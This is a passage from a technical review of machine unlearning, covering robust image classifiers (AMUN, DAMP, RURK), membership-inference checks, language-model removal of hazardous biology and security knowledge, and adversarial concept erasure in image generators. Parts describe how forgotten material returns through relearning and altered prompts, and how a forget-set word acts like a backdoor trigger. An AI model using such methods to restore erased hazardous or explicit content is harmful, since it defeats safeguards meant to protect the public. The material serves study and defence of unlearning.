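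Suppose a robust network predicts "cat" up to a distance of 10 from the deleted photograph, and AMUN finds a "dog" point at 11, where distance is the largest change to any pixel value in steps of 1/255. Fine-tuning on these two points without perturbing them may move the boundary towards the midpoint, 5.5, which would make the photograph easy to attack with changes of up to 8. If the fine-tuning instead uses adversarial loss on both points, the network would have to predict "cat" from 0 to 8 and "dog" from 3 to 19, which is impossible between 3 and 8. An owner who wants to protect the retained images should therefore perturb those, but train on AMUN's stored examples without further perturbation.

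Unlearning should cause some loss of robustness at the deleted images. For a network retrained without them, they are test images, and about half of the test images in Schmidt and colleagues' network were open to attack. AMUN stores a successful attack for every deleted image and trains the network so that the attack still works, which may remove too much robustness. The more serious danger is that the decision boundary also moves near retained and test images.

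That danger grows with the distance to the stored example. No experiment varied this distance on adversarially trained networks, but a test on ordinary networks provides indirect evidence. When a variant of FGSM replaced PGD in AMUN, it found closer examples for fewer than 4% of images and usually found much more distant ones. With the retained set available and half the training data to forget, test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.4%. Without the retained set and with 10% to forget, the membership inference attack's AUROC rose from 52.2% to 56.6%. More distant examples were thus associated with worse forgetting or lower accuracy, which is a concern for robust networks because they have only distant examples.

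The search also takes longer. If the nearest adversarial example is eight times as far away, the owner needs three more doublings, each with fifty PGD steps. For 5,000 deleted images, that adds 750,000 forward and backward passes, the same number as in 15 clean epochs on CIFAR-10.

### AMUN on robust networks

*AMUN* reports tests on two kinds of robust ResNet-18, all trained on CIFAR-10. One kind was adversarially trained with TRADES. The other had no adversarial training but had a controlled Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can grow on its way to the output.

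| Network and random forget set | Method | Clean accuracy | Attack AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 10% | Retraining | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| | AMUN with retained set | 85.0% | 47.2% |
| | AMUN without retained set | 79.7% | 54.6% |
| Lipschitz control, 10% | Retraining | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| | AMUN with retained set | 86.9% | 49.1% |
| | AMUN without retained set | 87.6% | 49.6% |
| Lipschitz control, 50% | Retraining | 85.8% | 50.2% |
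| | AMUN with retained set | 87.4% | 49.4% |
| | AMUN without retained set | 87.4% | 49.6% |

These experiments show how well AMUN preserved clean accuracy and hid the deleted images from one strong attack. None reports robust accuracy after deletion, so they can't show whether the TRADES networks were still robust. The paper also doesn't state whether the fine-tuning of those networks used the TRADES loss or the ordinary one, which could determine whether they stayed robust.

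The clean accuracy of 85.0% is 3.3 points above the retrained network's, which may mean that fine-tuning traded robustness for clean accuracy. On the small network in the first section, weakening the TRADES penalty enough to raise clean accuracy from 81.7% to 85.0% would lower robust accuracy by about three points. Clean fine-tuning could lower it more.

But the figure may also be a misprint. The paper averages each method's absolute gap to retraining over four measures: accuracy on deleted, retained and test images, and the attack's AUROC. It reports an average gap of 1.02 points for this row, but the four listed values give at least 1.64. A test accuracy near 80.9% or 82.5% would match the reported average and would no longer be a warning sign.

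Forgetting was less complete on the TRADES networks than the claim of random guessing suggests. Without the retained set, the attack's AUROC was 54.6%, above the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy on the retained images was 87.5%, compared with 94.2% for the retrained network. With the retained set, the AUROC was 47.2%, below 50% by several times the reported standard deviation. The deleted images looked slightly less like training data than test images did, so an attacker who reversed the score would do better than guessing.

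On the Lipschitz-controlled networks, the AUROC stayed within a point of the retrained networks' in every case. This was an easier test, because smoother networks reveal less about their training data. Even on a retrained network with a forget set of 10%, the attack distinguished retained images from deleted ones with an AUROC of only 54.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

After half the training data was deleted, AMUN's networks had 1.6 points more clean accuracy than the retrained ones. The retrained networks learned from 25,000 images, while AMUN's started from weights trained on 50,000. AMUN's networks probably retain some of what they learned from the deleted half, although the attack couldn't identify individual images.

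Unlearning should also be tested on adversarially trained networks with repeated deletion requests. The AMUN paper reports such a test on an ordinary network, deleting five batches of 1,000 images one after another. Computing new adversarial examples on the updated network before each batch worked slightly better than computing them all on the original network. Recomputing them would take longer on a robust network.

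### Smoother networks through FastClip

The Lipschitz-controlled networks used FastClip, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny also used to smooth the members of his ensembles. FastClip limits each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch a change in its input. For many networks, multiplying these limits gives a limit on how much the whole network can stretch a change in its input.

FastClip first finds the direction that a layer stretches most. For a layer that computes $Mx+b$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Mx\|^2$ with respect to $x$ is $M^\top Mx$. If the trainer repeatedly replaces $x$ with this gradient and rescales it, $x$ turns towards the most-stretched direction. Standard software can compute the gradient without writing out $M$, which would be huge for a convolutional layer. The weights change little between training steps, so one repetition per step is enough to track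 the direction. Every hundred steps, FastClip reduces the stretch in that direction to the chosen limit.

Some earlier methods divided all the layer's weights by the same number instead. If a layer stretches three directions by factors of 3, 2 and 0.5 and the limit is 1, dividing by 3 gives factors of 1, 0.67 and 0.17, while clipping gives 1, 1 and 0.5 and so keeps more of what the layer learned.

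With ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 94.8% clean accuracy and 22.2% accuracy under fifty-step PGD. With FastClip, it had 95.3% and 24.5%. The gain is small because the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features between other layers, stretched them more as FastClip limited the convolutional layers. Without batch normalisation, the clipped network had 92.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% under PGD. All these robustness figures are from before any deletion, and the attack must be fairly weak, since even the ordinary network classified about a fifth of the attacked images correctly.

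In theory, smoothness should help AMUN by reducing $K$ in the bound. But it also moves the adversarial examples further from the original images, which increases $d$. At any misclassified point, the correct label has a probability below one half, so the loss there is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the loss at the original image is near zero, $Kd$ must be at least about 0.69, however smooth the network is. The measured distances don't settle how much $d$ increases. *AMUN* says in its text that more than 97% of adversarial examples were further away in clipped networks, but the axes described in the figure's caption imply the opposite. The text is more plausible, because smoother networks should need larger perturbations.

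### Training for longer before deletion

Another way to prepare a model is to train it for longer before any deletion. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* tests this by comparing early and late ("grokked") checkpoints. Its vision experiments used ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and deleted 15% or 50% of the images in two classes (1,500 or 5,000 images).

Continued training benefited most from starting at the late checkpoint rather than the early one. After it was used to delete the smaller set from a ResNet, test accuracy was 70.7% from the late checkpoint and 32.2% from the early one. With Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights according to their importance, accuracy was 80.9% and 71.8%, respectively. The late network was already more accurate before deletion, at 80.7% against 73.7%, so part of its advantage is unrelated to forgetting.

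The proposed explanation is that late networks keep the forget and retained sets more separate. In the ResNet, the cosine similarity between the two sets' gradients fell from 0.999 at the early checkpoint to 0.426 at the late one. When the similarity is near 1, any step that raises the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retained set. At a fully converged minimum, the summed gradients of the two sets would point in opposite directions, so the early network had probably not finished training. The comparison is therefore partly between an unfinished network and a finished one.

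The study also does not compare its main results with retrained networks. It counts lower accuracy on the deleted images as better forgetting, but a retrained network would score about as well on those images as on test images from the same classes. Judged against retraining, the late network looks good after Fisher forgetting, with 80.4% accuracy on the deleted images and 80.9% on the test set.

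The evidence on robustness is weak. After unlearning, the reported accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.20 was 0.181 for the late checkpoint and 0.112 for the early one. Guessing among ten classes would give 0.10, so the early checkpoint did barely better than chance. The attack is labelled PGD in the text but FGSM in the table. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation is 51/255, more than six times the usual budget. FGSM seems more likely, because a properly run PGD attack of that size should reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to about zero.

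Reaching the late checkpoint took five to six times as long as normal training. At Shafahi and colleagues' speed, seven-step adversarial training would then take about three weeks instead of four days, and training that long could also cause robust overfitting. The study found some of the same benefits with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. This would be more practical to try on a robust network.

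### Removing a whole class with DAMP

When an employee leaves, the owner of a staff face recogniser may need to delete that employee's whole class. Hatami and colleagues developed DAMP for this task, which edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning. They tested it on ordinary networks.

DAMP divides the network into five stages. At each stage it computes the average feature vector of every class, then finds the part of the deleted class's average that no combination of the retained averages can reproduce. Suppose the retained averages are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and the deleted class's average is $(1,1,2)$. The remaining part is $(0,0,2)$, so the direction to remove is $q=(0,0,1)$. The next layer's weights $W$ become

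$$W'=W(I-\alpha qq^\top).$$

The strength $\alpha$ increases with the depth of the stage and with how well a simple classifier can pick out the deleted class there. If that classifier is right 90% of the time at stage 3 of 5, then $\alpha=(2\times0.9-1)\times\tfrac35=0.48$, and the next layer responds about half as strongly to $q$. The edits are stronger in deeper stages because features there are more specific to particular classes.

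When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the edit never increases how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. This is encouraging for robustness but proves little, because the edit may also reduce the correct class's lead over the others. In one transformer experiment, Hatami and colleagues added 3.0 to every $\alpha$. Unless they capped the result, that edit reversed the layer's response to $q$ and at least doubled the size of that response.

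On the retained classes, DAMP's network had 81.9% accuracy under FGSM, 1.8 points above the retrained network, and 65.1% under PGD, 1.1 points below it. Logit masking came about as close to the retrained network. The reported percentages are consistent with a test on 9,000 images, so DAMP and masking differ by only 13 images under PGD. Unlike masking, DAMP also removes traces of the forgotten class from the network's features, and it did so without visibly reducing robustness in this one test.

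DAMP did worse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task. After it deleted 5% of the classes from a small convolutional network, accuracy on the retained classes was 34.7%, compared with 54.7% after retraining. The owner of an adversarially trained network could compute the averages from both clean and perturbed images, but Hatami and colleagues didn't test this.

In a test of repeated requests, nine CIFAR-10 classes were deleted one after another from an ordinary network. With DAMP, accuracy on the deleted classes stayed at or near 0%. With random relabelling, accuracy after the second deletion was 0% on the newly deleted class but averaged 44.5% across the first two, so accuracy on the first must have returned to 89%, perhaps because the second round's training data still included that class. An owner who fine-tunes after every request should exclude all previously deleted data and retest the earlier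 deletions each time.

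## Checking the deletion and the robustness afterwards

After a deletion, the owner of a robust model has to check that the deleted data no longer influences the model and that the model still withstands attacks. The two checks overlap because an adversarially trained network resists perturbations of its training images much better than perturbations of new images. A successful deletion should remove this extra resistance for the deleted images without making the model less robust on other images.

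### Membership inference on robust models

The simplest membership inference test uses the probability that the model assigns to an image's correct label. This probability is usually higher for images the model was trained on, so the tester guesses "training image" whenever it exceeds a threshold. With equal numbers of training and test images, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran this test on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They also introduced a version that first perturbs the image with PGD and then applies the threshold. For each network they used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, so a real attacker, who has to estimate it, would probably do slightly worse. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

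| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership test, clean inputs | Membership test, perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| PGD | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| TRADES | 76.1% | 46.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

The second and third columns explain most of the last column. On the PGD-trained network, a tester who ignored the probabilities and guessed "training image" whenever the attack failed would be right 74.7% of the time. On the ordinary network, the attack succeeds on every image, so perturbing the inputs removes the small signal that clean inputs gave.

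Perturbed inputs helped more on photographs of 38 people's faces. On the PGD-trained face recogniser, the clean test was right 61.7% of the time and the perturbed test 68.8%. However, the clean test did better on a CIFAR-10 network that was trained with a weaker form of adversarial training and withstood attacks on only 41% of its training images.

The leak grew with the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, the perturbed test was right 66.5% of the time at a budget of 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. The leak also varied a lot between classes. Song and colleagues built a stronger test that perturbs each image towards each of the nine wrong labels in turn, and it was right for 90.6% of cat images but only 68.9% of car images.

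These figures are from 2019 and depend on how much more robust a network is on training images than on test images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a regularisation method cut this gap from 29 points to 3, and the accuracy of the perturbed test fell from 64.5% to 51.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 87.0%. Song and colleagues left open whether robustness must always reduce privacy. A network that trains on millions of synthetic images and sees most of them only once probably has a smaller gap than theirs, so owners should measure the gap in their own model.

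### Using the test after a deletion

To check a deletion, the tester compares the model's outputs on the deleted images with its outputs on test images. If the forget set was chosen at random, a model retrained without those images responds to both groups alike, so the test should distinguish them no better than guessing.

The tester should run the test on the original model first. If it can't distinguish the forget set from test images before the deletion, it can't show afterwards that the deletion worked. Adversarial training makes the difference easier to detect. In a forget set of 100 images, about 96 would withstand an attack on Song and colleagues' PGD-trained network before the deletion and about 47 after retraining, a difference of roughly ten standard errors. On their ordinary network, the tester could only compare clean accuracy, which would be 100% before the deletion and 95% after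 retraining, a difference of little more than two standard errors.

Some versions of the test have no known score that a successful deletion should reach, so their results can't be interpreted without a retrained model for comparison. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, trained a classifier to separate retained images from test images and then applied it to the deleted ones. On a network retrained without the deleted images, it labelled only 22.5% of them as unseen, so an owner who expected a figure near 100% would have rejected a perfect deletion.

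A model can also pass a membership test without forgetting anything. Song and colleagues divided a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes every prediction less confident without changing any predicted label. This alone lowered the test's accuracy. Counting how many deleted images withstand an attack avoids the problem, since that count depends on predicted labels.

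A test can do little better than guessing on average and still reliably identify a few people's deleted images. For example, if it identifies 1% of the deleted images with certainty and guesses on the rest, it is right 50.5% of the time. The owner should therefore also check whether the model classifies unusually many deleted images more confidently than nearly all test images.

### Residual knowledge

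A deleted photograph may pass the membership test while slightly altered copies of it still give the deletion away. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. For a deleted image $x$ with label $y$, they define it as

$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained model, and $x'$ is a random copy of $x$ within a distance $\tau$. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that some influence of the photograph remains. The figure for a forget set is the average of the ratios for its images.

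The average ratio is a poor measure because it tends to exceed 1 even for two equally good models. Suppose one retrained model recognises 80% of the copies of one image and 40% of the copies of another, and a second retrained model does the reverse. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. The ratio is also undefined when the retrained model recognises none of the copies. It is safer to compare the average share of copies each model recognises.

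### Why some disagreement is unavoidable

Hsu and colleagues argue that an unlearned model and a retrained one will almost always disagree somewhere near a given input. They scale every input to length 1, so that all inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and assume that the two models disagree on at least half of its surface. A theorem about high-dimensional spheres then limits the share of points that are further than $\tau$ from any disagreement to

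$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\tau^2/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072. With $\tau=0.03$, the limit is 16%, so at least 84% of points have a disagreement within that distance. Moving a photograph of medium brightness that far changes each pixel value by about 4/255. With $\tau=0.1$, practically every point has a disagreement within that distance.

The assumption looks too strong, because two models that differ by a small deletion should agree on far more than half of all inputs. But the argument also works with a weaker assumption. If the models disagree on only 1% of the sphere, applying the same theorem twice shows that at least 84% of points lie within 0.082 (about 10/255 per pixel value) of a point where they disagree.

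The result is less alarming than it sounds. Almost every point on the sphere is random static, and the theorem doesn't apply to any particular photograph. It also doesn't show that the unlearned model, rather than the retrained one, recognises the altered copy. Most importantly, training involves chance, so two retrained models also disagree with each other. Hsu and colleagues did not measure that disagreement, and they treat exactly unlearned and retrained models as identical. Disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one is evidence of leftover influence only if it exceeds the disagreement between two retrained models.

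### What RURK changes

Hsu and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method, RURK, to reduce residual knowledge. It trains on the retained images as usual and also raises the loss on perturbed copies of the deleted images. In its full form, it searches around each deleted image for copies that the model still recognises. On the deleted images, this reverses the min-max objective of adversarial training:

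$$\max_\theta\min_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

RURK raises the lowest loss near a deleted image, so the network misclassifies every image close to it. To save time, the main experiments skip the search for the point with the lowest loss. Instead, they add random noise to each deleted image once per step and raise the loss on both the noisy and the unaltered image.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Hsu and colleagues deleted 2,000 aeroplanes, half of those in the training set, from an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. RURK's network had 92.6% clean accuracy, compared with 93.3% after retraining. On average over four standard measures, it was 2.65 points from the retrained network. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retained set was 2.71 points away, so the two methods practically tied. Larger differences appear when the deleted aeroplanes are noisy:

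| Network | Recognised without noise | With noise of 0.013 | With noise of 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 99.4% | 83.4% |
| Retrained | 89.8% | 85.2% | 73.3% |
| RURK | 88.9% | 76.7% | 38.1% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 86.4% | 49.9% | 9.1% |

The noise level is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value, and 0.031 is about 8/255. The original network recognises about ten percentage points more of the noisiest copies than the retrained one, which is real leftover influence. Hsu and colleagues report that continued training on the retained images left residual knowledge close to the original network's.

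RURK removes this excess, but it leaves the network less able to recognise the deleted images than if it had never seen them. At the highest noise level, RURK's network recognises 35 percentage points fewer of the copies than the retrained network does. It also disagrees with the retrained network on 53% of those copies, while the original network, before any deletion, disagrees on only 26%. When Hsu and colleagues then trained the networks on the deleted aeroplanes, the retrained network needed about 17 epochs to bring its loss on them near the original level, and RURK's needed more than 30.

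The last row is a reason to be cautious about the measure. Noisy fine-tuning continues training on the retained images and adds random noise to each weight update. It never uses the deleted aeroplanes, so its fall to 9.1% probably reflects a general loss of resistance to noise. Yet Hsu and colleagues use this network to estimate that about 7% of deleted images show residual knowledge at this noise level. Some images will also have a ratio above 1 by chance in any pair of models. Their experiment with 1,000 training images provides stronger evidence. In it, a method based on a linear approximation of the network recognised 78.8% of the noisiest copies, compared with 68.8% for retraining.

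Increasing $\tau$, the distance over which RURK forgets, lowers clean accuracy and makes the network misclassify more of the deleted images. In the small experiment, the network had 93.8% clean accuracy at $\tau=0.03$ and misclassified 5.7% of the deleted images. At $\tau=0.10$ it had 87.8% clean accuracy and misclassified 29.7% of them. The retrained network had 94.8% clean accuracy and misclassified 8.3% of them. A larger $\tau$ also weakens any formal deletion guarantee.

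### What changes when the model is robust

None of these networks had adversarial training, and Hsu and colleagues leave open whether it would hinder unlearning or increase residual knowledge. Adversarial training also keeps predictions constant around many images the network wasn't trained on. Song and colleagues' PGD-trained network classified 87% of test images correctly, and about 47% under attack. These figures allow a rough prediction for a network retrained without some random images. It should recognise nearly all noisy copies of about 87% of them, and for about 47%, PGD should find no copy within the budget that the network misclassifies. Recognising altered copies of a deleted photograph is therefore normal for a robust model.

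Random noise is a weak test for such a model because the retrained model already recognises 87% of the noisy copies. Even if the original recognised all of them, the ratio of the averages would be only about 1.15. PGD copies separate the models far better. The original withstands the attack on 96% of the images and the retrained model on 47%, a ratio of about 2. As in any robustness test, the attack has to be computed separately for each model.

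Suppose the forget set has 2,500 random images. About 2,400 withstand PGD on the original model, and about 1,170 should do so after retraining. If 1,500 still withstand it after unlearning, the data probably still has some influence. If only 500 do, the deletion has gone too far.

Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 tolerable, because the model can then no longer recognise the deleted images. This is risky for a robust model. Noisy copies within the budget get the same prediction as the clean image, so fine-tuning can make the network misclassify them only by making it misclassify the clean image too, or by undoing the consistency that adversarial training created. The network uses the same features to classify deleted and retained aeroplanes, so the damage may spread to other aeroplanes. Nobody seems to have measured how far it spreads.

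Going too far also endangers privacy, because the deletion itself could identify the people who asked for it. RURK's CIFAR-10 network recognises only 38% of the noisy copies of deleted aeroplanes. Suppose that it recognises noisy copies of new aeroplanes as often as the retrained network does, 73% of the time. An attacker who guesses "deleted" whenever the network misclassifies a noisy copy would then be right 68% of the time.

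For a robust model, the owner could stop fine-tuning once the share of deleted images that the model classifies correctly under PGD has fallen to the share for comparable test images. Meanwhile, adversarial loss on the retained images would have to preserve the model's robustness on other images. This combination is untested.

### When retraining takes too much computation

A retrained model would treat randomly chosen deleted images like test images. The owner can therefore partly check the deletion without retraining, by testing whether the unlearned model also treats the two sets alike. If the deleted images are mostly aeroplanes, the comparison should use test images of aeroplanes.

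This can't reveal damage that affects both groups equally. To detect such damage, the owner can compare the unlearned model's robust accuracy on test images with the original model's. By the earlier estimates, losing a random 5% of the data should lower robust accuracy by roughly 0.2 to 1.2 points, so a much larger drop suggests that the deletion method caused the damage.

A few retrained models can also be used to study many deletions. To find out how much single images influence a network, Song and colleagues left out ten training images, one from each class, retrained, and measured how much the network's confidence in those ten changed. Six retrainings gave them results for 60 images, and the robust network was more sensitive to its training data than the ordinary one.

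An owner can use the same idea to rehearse a deletion before any real request arrives. While building the original model, the owner trains a second one without 2,500 randomly chosen images, then deletes those images from a copy of the original and compares the result with the second model. This takes one extra training run, and the owner can reuse the second model to test any number of methods and settings. A random sample can't show what happens when all the images in a request come from one small region, so unusual requests still need their own tests.

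If even one extra run takes too much computation, the owner can do a trial run with a tenth of the data, which takes about a tenth of the time. A network trained on so little data overfits more and is less robust, so the trial may show which of two methods reduces robustness less, but it can't predict how much robustness the full model will lose.

### A list of checks

Robust accuracy should be broken down by class, because a ten-point drop in one of ten classes lowers the overall figure by only one point. But each CIFAR-10 class has just 1,000 test images, so the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 2.2 points. With ten classes, at least one will change by more than twice the standard error by chance in over a third of comparisons. A class that appears to have lost robustness should therefore be tested again with another training run.

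Small losses can also add up over successive deletions. If each monthly batch lowers robust accuracy by 0.3 points, the model loses 3.6 points in a year. Comparing each model with the previous month's would not reveal this decline, because each drop is smaller than the sampling error of one CIFAR-10 test. The owner should compare every new model with the same fixed reference, and replace that reference after each full retraining.

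The comparisons below assume a retrained model, or the best available substitute, and the same strong attack on every model, preferably AutoAttack.

| Check | Comparison | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Retrained model on test images | If lower, the deletion step was too large. If higher, fine-tuning may have traded robustness for clean accuracy. |
| Robust accuracy, overall | Retrained model on test images | The deletion method did damage beyond the effect of having less data. |
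| Robust accuracy, by class | Retrained model on each class | The damage is concentrated, often in the class that lost the most images. |
| Robust accuracy near the deleted images | Retrained model on the deleted images and on the test images closest to them | Too high on deleted images: their influence remains. Too low: the method forgot too much. Low on nearby test images: a new weak spot, perhaps from hostile requests. |
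| Membership inference, clean and perturbed inputs | Retrained model, deleted against test images | Success on both: the data is still there. Success only on perturbed inputs: the method lowered confidence in the images but left the extra robustness around them. |
| Drift over successive deletions | Latest fully retrained model, with all earlier forget sets tested again | A steady fall: errors are accumulating and a full retraining is due. Renewed recognition of old forget sets: later fine-tuning has undone earlier deletions. |

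## Language models and image generators

Unlearning in generative models usually aims to remove a concept or a body of knowledge, such as nudity in pictures or facts about dangerous viruses. A retrained model is hard to use as the standard of comparison because nobody can list every document from which a language model learned virology, and retraining a model with billions of weights takes far too much computation. Without a retrained model, researchers can't tell how much of any damage comes from the unlearning method.

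Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey unlearning methods for language models up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They distinguish true forgetting, where the model matches one retrained without the data, from suppression, where it stops giving the information under ordinary use. None of the methods they review achieves true forgetting. Suppression may be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but they consider true forgetting the minimum for hazardous knowledge.

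In research on unlearning in language models and image generators, "robust" usually means that the forgotten material doesn't come back. Few of these models had the kind of adversarial training used on classifiers, so most have no trained resistance to perturbed inputs for unlearning to destroy. The nearest equivalent in language models is training to refuse harmful requests.

### Forgotten words in harmless questions

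Unlearning can make a language model fragile on knowledge that it should keep. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, removed hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from the language model Zephyr-7B. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after replacing one wrong answer in each question with a virus name that is common in the forget set. A question about a facial nerve, for example, had a virus among its four answers. They left the correct answers unchanged, so the questions should have become slightly easier, as they did for the original model.

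| Model | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU | MMLU with virus name | MMLU with virus name, after noise remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO + KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO + MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO + MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

RMU pushes the network's internal representation of the forget set towards a random vector. NPO is a more stable form of gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". KL and MSE penalise changes in the model's output on retained text.

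Across all nine methods, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by at most 5 points. On questions with the virus name added, accuracy fell by an average of 13 points for the three RMU-type methods and 26 points for the other six. DPO + MSE did no better than guessing. As in classifiers, a test on unaltered inputs misses most of the damage. A single common word was enough to cause it, without an attacker having to search for a harmful input.

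Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden fault that a trigger in the input activates. The objective of RMU shows how one could arise:

$$\alpha_f\,\|z_\theta(x^f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha_r\,\|z_\theta(x^r)-z_{\theta^*}(x^r)\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the representation at one layer, $x^f$ and $x^r$ are texts from the forget and retained sets, $u$ is the random vector, $c$ sets its size, and the two $\alpha$ values are weights. The first term trains the network to turn words from the forget set into noise. If one of those words then appears in a harmless question, it can disturb the representation of the whole question. Accuracy on the altered questions fell as $c$ increased. Phrases closest in meaning to their source documents also did more harm than unrelated ones.

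The problem also affects ordinary questions on neighbouring subjects. Another model, Llama-3-8B, scored 34.7% on MMLU's college biology questions after RMU, and 60.4% with the noise remedy.

### How much the noise remedy explains

The remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the original model's representation of each retained text and uses the result as the training target. It needs no extra passes through the network. It improved accuracy on the altered questions by between 3 and 31 points for all nine unlearning methods, and changed accuracy on the unaltered ones by less than a point. For the five methods in the table, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points, so forgetting became slightly weaker.

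These gains may be slightly overstated, because Dang and colleagues tried ten or more noise levels and reported the best. Simple weight decay, which keeps the weights small, also did better than the remedy in one of the nine cases. In another, a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's values during training, scored well on the altered questions (58.7%) but had forgotten almost nothing, as it still scored 51.9% on the hazardous ones.

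A theorem in the same paper gives the probability that the noise cancels the effect of a forget-set word as about

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+r}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance from the word, $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise, and $r$ is the ratio of the loss's steepness with the word to its steepness without it. The probability rises with $\nu$ but never exceeds one half. This is weak support for the remedy. The proof adds zero-mean noise to the change in loss, so the average change stays the same. More noise makes the word's effect more likely to disappear in a given case, but it also makes large errors more likely.

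Another difficulty with RMU is that adding fresh, zero-mean noise to the target of a squared error only adds a constant to the average loss, so the best weights stay the same. The improvement must then come from how noise affects a short training run, here 500 steps. Adam, the optimiser, may take smaller steps when gradients are noisy and so change the model less, which would fit the slightly weaker forgetting. One could test this by weakening plain RMU until it forgets as much as the noisy version, then comparing the two on the altered questions.

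This remedy makes a model steadier on the material it retains, but it can also make the unlearning easier to undo. The noise-trained models relearned the forgotten material faster from a few examples, and they generally recovered more of it after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

### Adversarial training for image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network, the UNet, uses them to predict the noise to remove at each step. Researchers can fine-tune the model to stop drawing a concept, but slightly altered prompts often bring the concept back.

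Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, addressed this with a method called AdvUnlearn. It builds on an earlier erasure method, ESD. If the original model predicts noise $p(c_e)$ for the unwanted concept $c_e$ and $p(\varnothing)$ for an empty prompt, ESD trains the new model to predict

$$p(\varnothing)-\big[p(c_e)-p(\varnothing)\big].$$

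For example, if the two predictions are 3 and 2, the new target is 1. The prompt now steers the picture away from the concept as much as it used to steer towards it.

AdvUnlearn adds an attacker, which gives the objective two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{keep}}(\theta)
\qquad\text{with}\qquad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c').$$

At the lower level, the method searches for a small change to the prompt that makes the current model behave as the original did for the unwanted concept. At the upper level, it applies the ESD step to that altered prompt. The term $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes in the model's predictions for harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" an everyday object. Unlike in standard adversarial training, the two levels use different losses.

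The next table gives results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the percentage of test prompts for which an attack made the model generate nudity again. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.2% | 18.18 |
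| ESD with adversarial prompts | UNet | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Training the UNet on adversarial prompts alone makes the model more resistant but damages its images. Adding the keep term restores most of the image quality but loses much of the resistance. Training the text encoder instead gives a far better balance between the two. The encoder is also smaller than the UNet, so it trains faster, and it can be reused in other models.

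These figures don't show how much of the encoder's resistance comes from adversarial training, because they don't include an encoder trained with the keep term but without the attacker. ESD made the encoder even more resistant without any adversarial prompts, though it ruined the pictures. Varying the attacker's strength gives some indirect evidence. Attack success was 21.1% with thirty search steps and 28.9% with one. The percentages fit a test on 142 prompts, so the difference would be only 11 prompts. The one-step version cut the time per training iteration from 79 to 12 seconds, or from about 22 hours to three and a half for the full 1,000 iterations.

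Erasing a narrower concept did less harm to image quality. With AdvUnlearn, attack success for Van Gogh's style fell to 2%, compared with 36% for ESD, and FID was 16.96. For churches, attack success was 6% and FID was 18.06. The church test had 50 prompts, so 6% means three successes, and the Van Gogh percentages fit a test of the same size. The test attack did differ from the one used in training, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to resist a single method.

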